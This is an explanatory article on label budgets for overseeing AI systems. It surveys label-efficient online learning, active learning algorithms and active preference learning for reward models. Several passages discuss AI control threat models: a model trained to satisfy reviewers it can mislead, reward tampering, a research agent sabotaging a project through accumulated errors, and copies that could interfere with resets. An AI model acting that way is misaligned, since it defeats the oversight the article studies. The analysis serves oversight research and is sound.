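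Because of drift, a developer has to keep collecting labels, and has to collect them quickly enough to retrain before the best filter changes again. At 100 labels a day, a developer has about 3,000 after a month, enough to guarantee an excess of no more than 5.5 percentage points. This pessimistically assumes that the system starts from nothing after each change, when most changes probably leave much of what it has learned intact.

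### Consulting a person before acting

In all of these schemes the system acts first and learns from the label later, so even a labeled decision can be a mistake. Russo and colleagues study a system that can instead ask for the best action before it decides. Their example is content moderation, where an expert can review a limited number of posts and the software handles the rest.

Let q be the number of consultations, and suppose that the system gets feedback only on those decisions. The bound on total regret is then the smaller of

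T√(2 ln n / q) and T² ln n / q²

The first is the ordinary label-efficient bound. The second becomes smaller once q passes roughly T^(2/3). For 100 candidates, this happens at about 61,000 consultations in 10 million decisions, or 6.1 million in 10 billion. Over 10 million decisions, the guarantee is at most 68,000 extra mistakes with 200,000 labels after the fact, compared with about 11,500 with 200,000 consultations beforehand.

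The improvement is larger than one might expect from getting 200,000 decisions right. Regret compares the system with the best fixed policy, which also makes mistakes. If that policy makes many mistakes, the expert's answers often beat it, and these gains offset losses elsewhere. The system can identify the best policy more easily when that policy makes few mistakes. Russo and colleagues show that the two effects together reduce regret across the whole sequence, including the decisions that no expert saw.

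The drawback is that the system has to wait for an answer, which it doesn't under Christiano's coin scheme. Below the crossing point, the guarantee is no better than the one for labels that arrive later, so in a low-stakes setting the wait may not be worth it. Consultation is easier to justify when a mistake is irreversible. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) points out that most regret guarantees exclude this case.

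### Objections to the low-stakes assumption

One commenter on Christiano's post argued that the low-stakes assumption removes less of the problem than it seems to. The model can adjust after meeting each new situation, so it never has to generalize very far, but its reviewers have to judge it correctly in every one. If an AI system starts producing chemistry that its reviewers do not understand, retraining on their labels will teach it to satisfy them, and using 92,000 such labels will make it better at satisfying them without correcting their mistakes.

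Christiano partly anticipates this in the post. He describes moving from questions that people can evaluate to ones they can't as a core issue, and expects that a good objective will require some way to find out what the model knows. So when stakes are low, there is time to correct a model, but someone still has to recognize the correct answer.

Another commenter asked whether the low-stakes assumption also sets aside the danger of a system tampering with its own rewards. Christiano replied that the assumption is about the situation in which people use the AI, so it doesn't set aside high stakes that the training method itself creates. He conceded that the situation and the training method aren't perfectly separate, because U depends partly on how training works. The commenter accepted the main point and revised a draft newsletter opinion on the post.

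Another objection is that regret is measured only against the best model that training could find. If a company would otherwise employ people who would do better than any such model, the system could have almost no regret and still be a poor replacement for them. Knowing how many labels are needed to reach low regret is therefore not enough to decide whether the company should have deployed the system.

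In the post, Christiano himself raises the most serious worry. In a world with so many safeguards that any large change takes thousands of small steps, no single decision would matter much, but AI could still make things steadily worse if people did not understand the steps. One commenter replied that some would say this has already happened, since most people do not understand what AI is doing and those in control of it do not object. In the bound, this harm belongs in the ρε′T term, and labels cannot reduce it if the judges approve of each step.

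Buhl and colleagues address a narrower version of the problem. They assume that every undetected error by the research agent does as much damage as possible, then ask how many errors it would need to sabotage a project. Suppose it would need 20, and it makes 1,000 decisions per session with an error rate of 0.5%. It would then make about five errors per session, too few for sabotage, but four sessions would be enough if the effects accumulated. They therefore plan to reset the datacenter after every session. This protection would fail if the agent interfered with the reset, or if separate copies acted toward the same end without communicating.

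## Algorithms that choose which items in a stream to label

The platform that needed 92,000 labels to find the best of 100 filters chose its posts at random. Labeling a post wastes money when all the filters agree about it, because the label then counts for or against all of them equally. Stream-based selection algorithms try to avoid this waste by deciding, as each item arrives, whether to request a label, based mainly on how much the remaining candidates disagree about the item.

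The main example is importance-weighted active learning, a 2008 method that sets a probability p of labeling each item and counts each labeled item 1/p times. Beygelzimer and colleagues proved limits on both its errors and the number of labels it requests.

### Setting the labeling probability

The algorithm starts with a set of candidate rules and measures each prediction by a loss between 0 and 1. When item number t arrives, it takes four steps:

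1. Set p to the largest difference in loss that the item could create between any two surviving candidates.
2. Flip a coin that comes up heads with probability p.
3. On heads, request the label and count the item 1/p times. On tails, count it zero times.
4. Average each survivor's weighted loss over all t items, and discard any candidate whose average is more than Δ above the lowest.

The slack Δ protects good candidates from bad luck. Its formula is

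Δ = √((8/t) × ln(2t(t + 1)|H|²/δ))

where |H| is the number of candidates and δ is the chance of failure that the developer accepts.

If the loss only records whether a prediction was right or wrong, p is 1 when any two survivors disagree and 0 when they all agree. The coin matters when candidates give graded predictions. Suppose a platform scores posts from 0 to 10, and four candidates turn the score into a probability that the post is harmful. Their thresholds are 2, 4, 6 and 8. Each candidate's probability rises steadily from 0% two points below its threshold to 100% two points above it. The loss is the gap between the prediction and the truth, so p is the gap between the highest and lowest surviving predictions.

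Here are six posts, with Δ fixed at 0.3 and the candidates listed in order of threshold:

| Post | Score | Survivors' predictions | p | Result | Average losses afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 100%, 100%, 100%, 75% | 0.25 | Tails, no label | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 100%, 100%, 50%, 0% | 1 | Harmful, counts once | 0, 0, 0.25, 0.50 (discard threshold 8) |
| 3 | 9 | 100%, 100%, 100% | 0 | No label | 0, 0, 0.17 |
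| 4 | 3 | 75%, 25%, 0% | 0.75 | Harmless, counts 1.33 times | 0.25, 0.08, 0.13 |
| 5 | 1 | 25%, 0%, 0% | 0.25 | Harmless, counts 4 times | 0.40, 0.07, 0.10 (discard threshold 2) |
| 6 | 5 | 75%, 25% | 0.5 | Harmful, counts twice | 0.14, 0.33 |

Threshold 4 now leads, and threshold 6 remains a candidate. The third post has the same score as the first but no chance of being labeled, because the only candidate that disagreed with the others about such posts has been discarded. The real formula discards candidates much more slowly than the fixed slack in this example. With four candidates and δ = 5%, it would discard none before the 130th post.

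The fifth post counts four times, but the survivors' predictions for it differed by only 0.25, so its label could move them at most one point apart. The same limit holds for every item, because p is never smaller than the gap between two survivors. Beygelzimer and colleagues use this limit to prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm never discards the best candidate and finally selects one whose expected loss is at most 2Δ higher.

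### Why labeling only uncertain items can fail

An older and simpler rule, uncertainty sampling, labels the items closest to the current model's decision boundary. It can settle on a wrong answer and stay there. Suppose that a filter flags every post above some threshold, and that posts come in four groups:

| Score | Share of posts | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | Harmless |
| 3 | 10% | Harmful |
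| 5 | 5% | Harmless |
| 8 | 40% | Harmful |

The best threshold is 2, which gets only the posts at 5 wrong, an error rate of 5%. If the first two labels come from the large groups at 1 and 8, the learner sets its threshold halfway between them, at 4.5. The nearest posts are those at 5, so it labels one of them next. It is harmless, and the threshold moves to 6.5. The nearest posts are then at 5 and 8, and every further label confirms the threshold. The filter misses all the harmful posts at 3, and its error rate stays at 10% however many more labels the learner gets.

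*Agnostic Active Learning* (Balcan, Beygelzimer and Langford, 2006) identifies the underlying difficulty, which is that when no candidate is perfect, one that does badly on the labeled items may still be the best on the items that actually arrive. In the example, threshold 2 looks bad at score 5, but nobody checks score 3, where it does well.

Importance-weighted active learning keeps threshold 2 until the evidence against it is clear. Thresholds 2 and 6.5 classify posts at 3 and at 5 differently, so the algorithm selects both groups for labeling while both thresholds remain. In 10,000 posts, about 500 will count against threshold 2 and 1,000 against threshold 6.5.

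Uncertainty sampling can also waste labels on questions that have no right answer. If reviewers split evenly on some kind of post, more labels will never make the learner certain about it. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) shows that such items are a problem for any algorithm that requests a label whenever it is uncertain. If such posts make up 1% of 10 million daily posts, the algorithm could request 100,000 labels a day for posts where both decisions are equally good.

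The guarantee for importance-weighted active learning allows p, the chance of labeling an item, to be 0 when all surviving candidates agree. This is safe only if new items keep coming from the same distribution and the developer will choose the final model from the same candidates. Otherwise, every item needs some chance of being labeled. Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that any rule for setting p will eventually find the best candidate as long as p never falls below some fixed minimum. But the guarantee weakens quickly as that minimum falls. With a minimum of 10%, it ensures only that the rule will need at most 200 times as many labels as ordinary supervised learning.

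Giving every item a minimum chance of being selected is easy. Farquhar and colleagues suggest selecting an item at random with a small probability and following the usual selection rule the rest of the time.

### How many labels selection saves

The number of labels saved depends mainly on the noise rate η, which is the error rate of the best candidate. It includes both inconsistent labels and cases no candidate can get right. Let ε be the extra error the developer will accept.

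Without noise, a learner can find a threshold on a line by the repeated halving described earlier. This takes on the order of log(1/ε) labels, compared with 1/ε for random labeling (Price and Zhou, 2023, *A Competitive Algorithm for Agnostic Active Learning*). For ε = 0.01%, that is about 14 labels instead of 10,000.

A learner that works on a stream must still wait for useful items, though the wait is negligible on a busy service. Once it has narrowed the threshold's location to 1/64 of the line, only one item in 64 will help it. It therefore sees roughly as many items as a random labeler would, but requests far fewer labels.

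Noise removes most of this advantage. Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that in the worst case, the number of labels has a floor that grows in proportion to

dη²/ε² with active learning, against dη/ε² with random labeling

Here d is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, a measure of how flexible the candidates are. It equals the largest number of items for which the candidates can produce every possible combination of answers. For η = 5% and ε = 1%, the formulas give

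- 0.05² / 0.01² = 25 labels per unit of d for active learning
- 0.05 / 0.01² = 500 labels per unit of d for random labeling

Active learning therefore saves at most a factor of 1/η, or about 20. Cutting ε to 0.1% raises both numbers a hundredfold, so the saving stays the same. At η = 25%, the highest noise rate the theorem covers, the saving falls to a factor of 4. Judgments of chat replies can be even noisier, since Meta's reward models agreed with single opinions about 60% of the time.

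These formulas omit constants, so they are better for comparing methods than for planning a budget. The proof's example gives a smaller reduction in labels than the formulas suggest. In that example, with η = 5% and ε = 1%, 86% of items have an obvious answer. The other 14% are spread over several difficult types, and for each type the labels split about 64 to 36. An active learner can skip the obvious items, but it still has to collect many labels of each difficult type to find out which answer is more common. A random labeler needs the same number of difficult labels, but 86% of its labels go to obvious items, so it needs about seven times as many labels in total.

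### The disagreement coefficient

No active learning algorithm can use fewer labels than the floor. Existing algorithms have usually needed more, by a factor that depends on how widely the good candidates disagree.

To calculate this factor, take every candidate that differs from the best one on at most a share r of items. Then find the share of items on which at least one of these candidates differs from the best. The disagreement coefficient θ is the largest value of

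(share of items in dispute) / r

over all values of r above a chosen minimum. *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (2014) calls it perhaps the most studied measure of complexity in the field.

For thresholds on a line with evenly spread items, θ is 2. Candidates that differ from the best threshold on 1% of items lie slightly to its left or right, so the region where they disagree covers 2% of items. Labels in that region can distinguish all of these candidates.

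The coefficient can also be very large. Suppose 1,000 users post equally often, the best filter flags nothing, and each of 1,000 alternatives flags every post by a different user. Each alternative differs from the best filter on only 0.1% of posts, but every post has one alternative that disagrees with the best filter. Then θ is 1,000, and a disagreement-based algorithm has no basis for skipping any post. *Agnostic Multi-Group Active Learning* (2023) notes that θ cannot exceed 1/ε, and that in many problems it stays bounded however small ε becomes.

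For a loss that counts mistakes, Beygelzimer and colleagues show that their algorithm requests at most about

4θ × (ηT + a term that grows roughly as √T)

labels from the first T items. With η = 5% and θ = 2, the long-run limit is 40% of items. At θ = 5 it reaches 100%, so the formula no longer promises any saving. *Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints* (2010), a follow-up, points out that the part proportional to ηT is unavoidable in the worst case. A deployed system with a steady noise rate may therefore have to label a steady fraction of its episodes if it wants to match the accuracy of labeling everything.

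Later algorithms depend less on θ. If the best possible method for a problem needs m labels, Price and Zhou's algorithm needs on the order of m × log|H|. They also show that improving on the log|H| factor is computationally intractable in general.

Hanneke (2025), in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning*, removed θ from the leading term. The number of labels in that term is always smaller than for random labeling, by a factor proportional to η. A developer with 5% noise can therefore hope for a large but limited saving, even when the candidates disagree widely.

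### Savings on real data

Beygelzimer and colleagues tested their algorithm on 2,000 images of handwritten 3s and 5s. It performed about as well as a learner that saw every label, but requested fewer than a third of them.

A second version avoids keeping a list of all surviving candidates. It labels the first tenth of the data, trains ten decision trees on random resamples of it, and uses their disagreement to set p for the rest, with a minimum of 10%. On five standard datasets, the results were:

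| Dataset | Labels requested | Error with selected labels | Error with all labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 40% | 14.1% | 14.5% |
| Spambase | 44.2% | 9.0% | 8.9% |
| Pima | 67.6% | 23.3% | 26.4% |
| Letter | 75.0% | 13.8% | 13.0% |
| Yeast | 82.2% | 28.8% | 28.6% |

The savings range from 18% to 60%, far less than the twentyfold reduction that the theory allows at 5% noise, partly because the design labels at least 19% of the data even when the trees agree about everything. The improvement on Pima probably means little, because the test set had only 230 items and the difference is about seven of them.

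*On the reusability of samples in active learning*, by Gijs van Tulder and Marco Loog, describes how the 2010 follow-up uses only two models to set p. The first is the model that best fits the existing labels. The second is the best-fitting model that gives the opposite answer for the new item. If the second model's error is almost as low, the existing labels provide little information about the item, so a new label is worth requesting. With the tuning constant set to 1 and 10,000 earlier items, the algorithm always requests a label when the error gap is 2 percentage points. The probability falls to about 10% at a gap of 10 points and 1.3% at 30 points.

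### Adaptive selective sampling

Castro and colleagues started with the standard regret guarantee for a learner that sees every label, then asked how rarely a learner could request labels without weakening that guarantee.

As in the filter example, each "expert" is a prediction rule whose weight falls when it is wrong. Let A be the weighted share of experts that predict "yes". The algorithm answers "yes" with probability A and requests a label with probability

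q = min(4A(1 − A) + λ/3, 1)

where λ is the learning rate, which controls how fast weights fall. If an expert is wrong on a labeled item, the algorithm multiplies its weight by e^(−λ/q), so mistakes on rarely labeled items count for more.

The paper's simulation had 50,000 rounds and 225 experts, for which the best λ is about 0.029. The rule then gives these probabilities:

| Weighted share predicting "yes" | Chance of requesting a label |
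|---|---|
| 50% | 100% |
| 90% | 37% |
| 99% | 5% |
| 100% | 1% |

The learner is guaranteed to make, on average, at most about 368 more mistakes than the best expert, which is the same guarantee it would have if it had seen all 50,000 labels.

Each simulated item was a random point between 0 and 1, and each expert used a different threshold. The correct threshold was 0.5, but labels were noisy everywhere and almost random near the middle. In the harder version, even the best expert was wrong 37.5% of the time. Across 500 runs, the selective learner had slightly higher regret than a learner that received every label, but used far fewer labels. It used even fewer in the easier version, where the best expert was wrong about 26% of the time.

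The simulation also showed how quickly extra labels reduced the error. In theory, halving the excess error in the harder version takes 2.8 times as many labels with random labeling and twice as many with good selection. In the easier version, it takes 2.5 and 1.6 times as many. The selective learner's results were consistent with the rates for good selection, although Castro and colleagues could not prove that it would achieve them.

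When one expert is consistently better than the rest by a margin g, the number of labels provably grows roughly as √n/g² over n rounds. The constants are large. With 225 experts and a margin of 10 percentage points, the proven limit for 50,000 rounds is about 1.9 million labels, which is useless because it exceeds the number of rounds. For 10 billion rounds, the limit is about 1.4 billion labels, or 14% of rounds. The simulation suggests that the actual numbers are much lower.

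### Very large weights

Importance-weighted active learning limits how much very large weights affect its own candidate models, but a developer may use the labels to train a different model, which lacks this protection.

Van Tulder and Loog built a dataset to show the danger. It has two dense clusters and a sparse ring of outliers, and each outlier has the opposite label from its nearest cluster. A linear model selected the items, and a model with curved boundaries learned from them. When 500 items were available, the curved model's error was 4.2% when trained on the selected items and 2.8% when trained on the same number of randomly chosen items. With 10,000 items available, the errors were 2.1% and 1.6%. In many runs, one outlier with a very large weight had pulled the boundary out of place. However, the problem was hard to produce on purpose, and it did not occur with two other types of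 model on this dataset.

A higher minimum labeling probability limits how large the weights can get but requires more labels. *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Sequential Decision Making* (Futami and Fujisawa, 2026) derives an upper limit on the expected gap between a model's weighted training loss and its true loss. This limit is inversely proportional to the minimum probability, so lowering the minimum from 10% to 1% makes the limit ten times larger if nothing else changes.

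If a service has 10 million episodes a day, giving each one a minimum 1% chance of being labeled requires at least about 100,000 labels a day. Lowering the minimum to 0.001% reduces this to about 100, but each failure found among episodes labeled at that rate then adds 100,000 to the estimated number of failures, which raises the estimated failure rate by one percentage point.

### Weighting in neural networks

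Farquhar and colleagues base their doubts about weighting in neural networks on experiments with networks of about 80,000 parameters, trained on images of digits using actively selected labels. Correcting the selection bias made the loss estimates more accurate, but the networks had slightly higher test loss and lower accuracy. The same correction clearly helped in linear regression.

They attribute this to two biases that partly cancel. A network can memorize its training data, which makes its training loss too low, while active learning selects unusually hard items, which makes the loss too high. Weighting removes only the selection bias. Linear regression has little capacity to memorize, so weighting brings its training loss closer to the true loss.

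The finding may not apply directly to language models, which have billions of parameters and have usually already been trained extensively. Farquhar and colleagues expect weighting to help more when some classes are much rarer than others, because active learning can greatly overrepresent the rare ones.

### Labels that outlive the model

A developer often keeps labels longer than the model that selected them. Meta, for example, deployed a new version of its chat characters about once a month. Labels that were useful for one model may be the wrong ones for the next.

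Van Tulder and Loog show that labels selected by one model can be worse than random labels for training another. Their example has four groups of points on a line, with labels that alternate between positive and negative. The two middle groups contain 98% of the points, and the groups at each end contain 1% each. A linear model can draw only one boundary, so it is most accurate when it separates the middle groups and gets the end groups wrong. It therefore selects few points from the end groups for labeling. A more flexible model could classify the end groups correctly, but the selected labels give it almost no examples from them. When the number of labels was small, the flexible model did worse with the selected labels than with random ones.

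Weighting does not solve this. If 1,000 random labels would include ten from one end, the active sample might include a single point with ten times the weight. The average is right, but one point provides much less information about the group than ten different points would.

Results on existing datasets varied. On a handwriting dataset, a linear model chose which examples to label using importance-weighted active learning, and the labels were then used to train more flexible models. One did better with these labels than with random ones, and another did about equally well with either set. On a mushroom dataset, importance-weighted selection was about as good as random labeling, while uncertainty sampling was much worse. In other cases, importance-weighted selection did worse than random labeling, and removing the weights sometimes helped.

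Van Tulder and Loog conclude that no selection method can guarantee labels that are useful to every later model. A developer who expects to replace the model therefore has a reason to label some episodes at random, even if those episodes improve the current model less than selected ones would.

### Errors that nobody disputes

Selection by disagreement works poorly when all the candidate filters make the same mistake. Suppose a new slang term makes 1% of posts harmful, and every filter classifies them as harmless with high confidence. Importance-weighted active learning would never select these posts for labeling. The same problem arises when developers have people label only the cases where an AI rater reports low confidence.

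Castro and colleagues' rule would label about five of the 500 such posts in 50,000 rounds, because it labels every post with at least 1% probability. But those labels would lower every expert's weight by the same factor, so the algorithm's predictions would not change. A person would have to notice the pattern and add a new candidate.

The minimum should therefore depend on how soon a developer needs to notice a shared error. If the error affects 1% of 10 million daily episodes, a minimum of 0.01% yields about 1,000 labels a day, about ten of them for affected episodes. The labels would cost about $20,000 a day at the invented price used earlier.

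### Drift and language models

After drift, the remaining thresholds may still agree on a label that is no longer correct. In the six-post example, the algorithm stopped labeling posts with a score of 9 after it discarded threshold 8. If a harmless new joke format later started to score 9, the algorithm would keep classifying those posts as harmful without requesting labels for them.

Castro and colleagues' method never permanently discards an expert, and their proof allows the best expert to do badly at first. But an expert that has fallen 1,000 mistakes behind has to make up most of that gap before it influences predictions again. After a sudden change, resetting the weights may be faster.

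*SiameseDuo++* (2025) is designed for drifting streams. It uses a pair of Siamese neural networks, which learn by comparing items with one another. The networks train on a new item only if the selection rule selects it for labeling and the budget allows another label.

Language models add a further difficulty, because a rating of one reply does not show how the other candidate replies would have been rated. Castro and colleagues expect this kind of feedback to require more exploration and a quite different analysis. Their algorithm is therefore better suited to classifiers that check a language model's work than to the model itself. Choosing which pairs of replies people should compare is a separate problem.

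*Nautilus Compass* (2026) selects cases to label for a classifier that detects persona drift, which is when a language-model agent departs from its intended role. The classifier gives each case a drift score, and the system prompts users to label first the cases that score within 0.05 of the boundary between normal and suspicious. The developers expect large gains from the first 10 labels, smaller ones from the next 100 and almost none after 1,000.

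This has not yet been confirmed in long-term use. The evaluation used artificial alerts inserted into a log file and did not measure at scale whether users are willing to provide labels. Like uncertainty sampling, the rule gives no priority to an agent that has drifted badly but still receives a comfortably normal score.

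## Learning preferences from fewer comparisons, from Atari to Gemma

Reward models such as Meta's learn from people's choices between two replies. Some comparisons are much more informative than others, so choosing the pairs well can reduce the number of labels needed. Experiments with simulated robots and Atari games made learning from comparisons practical.

### Comparing short clips

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained agents on these tasks without giving them the score. Instead, people watched two clips of the agent's behavior, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better clip. They could also call the clips equally good or decline to compare them. Each answer took three to five seconds on average.

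A reward model learned from these choices while the agent practiced. It predicts a reward for each moment of a clip and adds them up. It then converts the totals for two clips into the probability that a person prefers one of them, using the same formula as Meta's reward model but allowing for a 10% chance that the person answers at random. A clip that scores one point higher than the other then has a 71% chance of being preferred instead of 73%.

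With 700 human comparisons per task, the simulated robots performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips, a task with no ready-made score, from 900 comparisons in less than an hour. The Atari games took 5,500 comparisons each, with mixed results. In the racing game Enduro, the agent did better than a similar one trained on the score, because people gave it credit for getting closer to passing another car. In Q*bert, the agent never finished the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing.

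The comparisons had to continue throughout training. When the researchers collected them all at the start, the agent in Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies.

To choose the clips, Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models on different random samples of the comparisons. They drew many possible pairs from the agent's latest behavior and showed people the pairs on which the models' predictions varied most. They called this rule a crude approximation and suggested that a better one would estimate how valuable each answer would be. In some tasks, randomly chosen pairs worked better, so most of the saving in human time probably came from the reward model, which scored all the behavior that nobody watched.

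### Efficient exploration with Gemma

Disagreement gave much better results in an experiment at Google DeepMind. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a model with about nine billion weights from Gemma, Google's family of open-weight language models. They used 200,000 prompts on subjects such as writing, coding and science, and kept another 1,000 for the final evaluation. For each training prompt, the model produced two replies and received one judgment of which was better. The prompts came in batches of 64.

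The experiment compared four versions of the training process:

| Version | Source of the replies | When the models change | How it picks the two replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | The starting model | After all choices are in | At random |
| Periodic | The latest retrained model | Every 400 batches, starting again from the original weights | At random |
| Online | The current model | After every batch | At random from 16 replies |
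| Information-directed | The current model | After every batch | The most disputed pair among 16 replies |

The information-directed version needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match the offline version's performance with 200,000. At the invented price of $20 per label, that would cut the cost from $4 million to $400,000. The periodic version also improved on the offline one, but it did not retrain until it had 25,600 choices. By then, the information-directed version had passed the offline version's final result.

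Part of the gain comes from updating the model continuously, which keeps the comparisons relevant to the replies that the chatbot currently gives.

### The affirmative nudge

Earlier online methods often improved for a while and then got much worse. Restoring an older copy of the model or slowing its learning helped, but either fix limited its final performance. Asghari and colleagues instead made a small change to the training signal.

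Suppose the reward model gives reply A a 70% chance of beating reply B. The usual training signal is the chance of winning minus 50%, which is +0.2 for A and −0.2 for B, so training makes A more likely and B less likely. The affirmative nudge adds a small positive number to both signals. An illustrative nudge of 0.02 changes them to +0.22 for A and −0.18 for B.

The nudge stopped the collapse without slowing learning. A plausible explanation is that making a reply less likely does not determine what the model will write instead, so many such changes could move the model toward text worse than either reply. The nudge adds slightly more weight to replies the model already gives.

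### How the model finds a disputed pair

The information-directed version adds 100 small networks to the reward model, each of which separately estimates a reply's reward. They share most of their computation, so they increase the number of weights by well under 5%. Each starts from different random values and includes a part that never changes, which helps keep the estimates different where there are few labels.

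Sixteen replies can form 120 pairs. For each pair, every network estimates the chance that the first reply would win, and the algorithm selects the pair whose estimates have the highest variance. Three invented pairs show the effect:

| Pair | Estimated chance that the first reply wins | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All 100 networks estimate 50% | 0 |
| 2 | All 100 networks estimate 95% | 0 |
| 3 | Half estimate 90% and half estimate 10% | 0.16 |

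The algorithm selects the third pair because the answer will show which half of the networks was wrong. Ordinary uncertainty sampling would select the first pair, even though the networks all predict a tie.

In one example from the experiment, the task in the prompt was to say whether a comment about water intake was positive or negative. The pair with the least variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing. The pair with the most variance was "positive" and "Neutral."

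### Limits of the result

A simulator made the comparisons in place of people. It was based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger Google model that had trained on real human feedback. The simulator calculated the probability that a person would prefer each reply, then chose one at random according to those probabilities. This allowed for inconsistent answers, but not for fatigue or differences between reviewers. The same simulator judged the final models, so the experiment could not detect whether the chatbot had learned to exploit the simulator's mistakes.

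Asghari and colleagues also project that a million choices would be as good as a billion offline ones, a 1,000-fold gain. They fit a curve to each version's win rate against the starting model:

win rate after n choices = 1 − 0.5(n/a)^(−b)

Here a and b are constants that differ between versions, and the remaining losses shrink faster when b is larger. In the projection, a 50-fold increase in choices for the information-directed version, from 20,000 to a million, has the same effect as a 5,000-fold increase for the offline one. If it had the same effect as only a 1,000-fold increase, the gain at a million choices would be 200-fold. The offline experiment stopped at 200,000 choices, so no measurement supports its curve near a billion.

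The experiment's most important limitation for setting an oversight budget is that every prompt used for feedback got a label. The algorithm chooses which replies to compare, but the paper leaves the choice of prompts to future work. If a service handles 10 million episodes a day, 20,000 labels would cover 0.2% of one day's episodes, but the experiment does not show which 0.2% to label.

The method also depends on reviewers answering quickly. Collecting 20,000 choices takes about 310 batches, and the model changes after each one. Apart from computing time, the process takes a little over three days if reviewers return each batch in 15 minutes, but about ten months if they take a day. Using larger batches would shorten the process, but more of the questions would come from an outdated model.

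### Large gaps or close calls

The most disputed pair is not always the best one to train on. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) compared several ways to choose pairs from the replies of 30 open-weight models. They trained an eight-billion-weight model on each method's comparisons using direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one without a separate reward model. They also trained a reward model on each set. The table gives the improvement over the starting model in percentage points, first averaged over four chatbot benchmarks and then on one benchmark for reward models.

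| Rule for choosing the pair | Chatbot | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Two random replies | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Most uncertainty about which reply wins (InfoMax) | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Two replies that may both be the best (DTS) | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| One that may be the best and one that may be the worst (DRTS) | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality (DeltaUCB) | 12.0 | 33.9 |

Choosing comparisons by uncertainty alone produced a worse chatbot than choosing them at random. The two rules that favored large gaps in quality did much better. A chatbot trained on 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons chosen by these rules outperformed one trained on 60,000 random comparisons. Reward models needed more comparisons, about 40,000, to match the results from the original dataset.

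Melikidze and colleagues suggest that a large gap gives a clearer training signal. If both replies are good, DPO still makes one of them less likely, whereas a comparison between a good reply and a bad one teaches the model to avoid the bad one.

This does not necessarily contradict the Gemma experiment, which used comparisons differently. Asghari and colleagues asked for labels on disputed pairs to improve the reward model. When they trained the chatbot, they also used pairs with a large gap, made up of the replies with the highest and lowest predicted rewards. A developer with a separate reward model can therefore use its labels on disputed pairs and get the clear pairs from the reward model.

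The large-gap result also has limits. An AI judge supplied the labels, and the 30 models varied greatly in size, so their replies probably differed more than 16 replies from one chatbot would. A simple alternative used no labels. It paired replies from a large and a small Qwen model and assumed the large model's reply was better. This improved the chatbot by 13.7 points, but it improved the reward model by only 10 points, far less than random pairs did.

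Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, reach a different conclusion for reward models. They argue that labels should go to pairs whose winner is still in doubt, which are often close calls. Their simple rule gives each pair the score

(margin of error) − (size of the estimated difference in reward)

and asks about the pair with the highest score. Suppose the estimated difference is 3 ± 2 for one pair and 0.2 ± 0.5 for another. Older methods that reduce the largest uncertainty would ask about the first pair. But its range runs from 1 to 5, so the winner is already clear. The second range runs from −0.3 to 0.7 and includes zero. The scores are −1 and 0.3, so the rule asks about the second pair.

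The new method can save many labels when only a few comparisons are hard. The paper gives an example with d unrelated comparisons, where all but one have a reward difference of 1 and the last has a small difference ε. The older method needs on the order of d/ε² labels, while the new one needs on the order of d + 1/ε². If d is 1,000 and ε is 0.1, that is 100,000 labels against 1,100, ignoring constants and logarithms. Zhao and Jun also prove a guarantee for a more complicated algorithm, but it has to collect its labels a second time at the end because the proof requires choices that do not depend on earlier answers.

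The proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. It also treats every wrongly ordered pair as equally serious, but a chatbot does little harm by picking the slightly worse of two nearly equal replies. A reward model can therefore order more pairs correctly without making the chatbot much better. Zhao and Jun leave the effect on the chatbot an open question.

### Changing which replies exist

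A selection rule cannot choose a good reply for comparison if the chatbot never generates it. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a method called DEPO. DEPO represents each pair of replies as a list of numbers, tracks which kinds of pair past comparisons have covered, and adds a training bonus for kinds they have covered less.

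DEPO's gains were modest. After three rounds, the model trained with it won 41.6% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares a model's replies with those of a reference model. The win rate was 40.1% with the best earlier exploration method and 36.1% with ordinary DPO. On programming problems of medium difficulty, where the labels came from test results, the model trained with DEPO solved 18.8% and the one trained with ordinary DPO solved 14.5%.

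Exploration can also make a model temporarily worse. On a set of difficult science questions, every method's score fell in the second round, though DEPO's fell by less than the others'. This does no harm in a laboratory, but a deployed system would give some of those worse answers to its users.

### Choosing prompts as well as replies

*AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) takes up the problem that the Gemma experiment left open, using disagreement among reward models to decide which prompts need a costly label at all. The chatbot writes 20 replies to each prompt, and each reward model picks the reply it scores highest. If p is the share of reward models that pick a given reply, the disagreement score is the sum of −p ln p over the replies. With ten reward models, the score is 0 if they all pick the same reply, 0.69 if they split evenly between two, and 2.30 if each picks a different one.

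The algorithm splits each batch of prompts into high- and low-disagreement groups at the point that best separates their scores. It sends prompts in the first group to the costly judge. For each of the others, it selects the pair of responses for which the reward models' prediction is most confident and uses that prediction as the label. It uses these automatic labels to train the chatbot but never the reward models, because that could reinforce their mistakes.

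The algorithm also discards pairs that the individual reward models score as close to a tie. It keeps a pair if some models score one reply much higher and others score the other much higher, because a label can settle that disagreement. This differs from Zhao and Jun's rule, which may keep requesting labels for a near-tie until it finds the winner.

On Llama-3-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, the results on AlpacaEval 2 were:

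| Method | Costly labels | Win rate, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| Online DPO with random pairs | 38,400 | 40.5% |
| SEA, an earlier active method | 27,300 | 44.4% |
| AERO | 18,300 | 44.4% |

AERO therefore used a third fewer labels than SEA for the same result. To check that the choice of prompts mattered, Singhal and colleagues took a smaller model and compared AERO with a version that sent the judge the same share of prompts, chosen at random. The original AERO had a higher average win rate at every label budget they compared.

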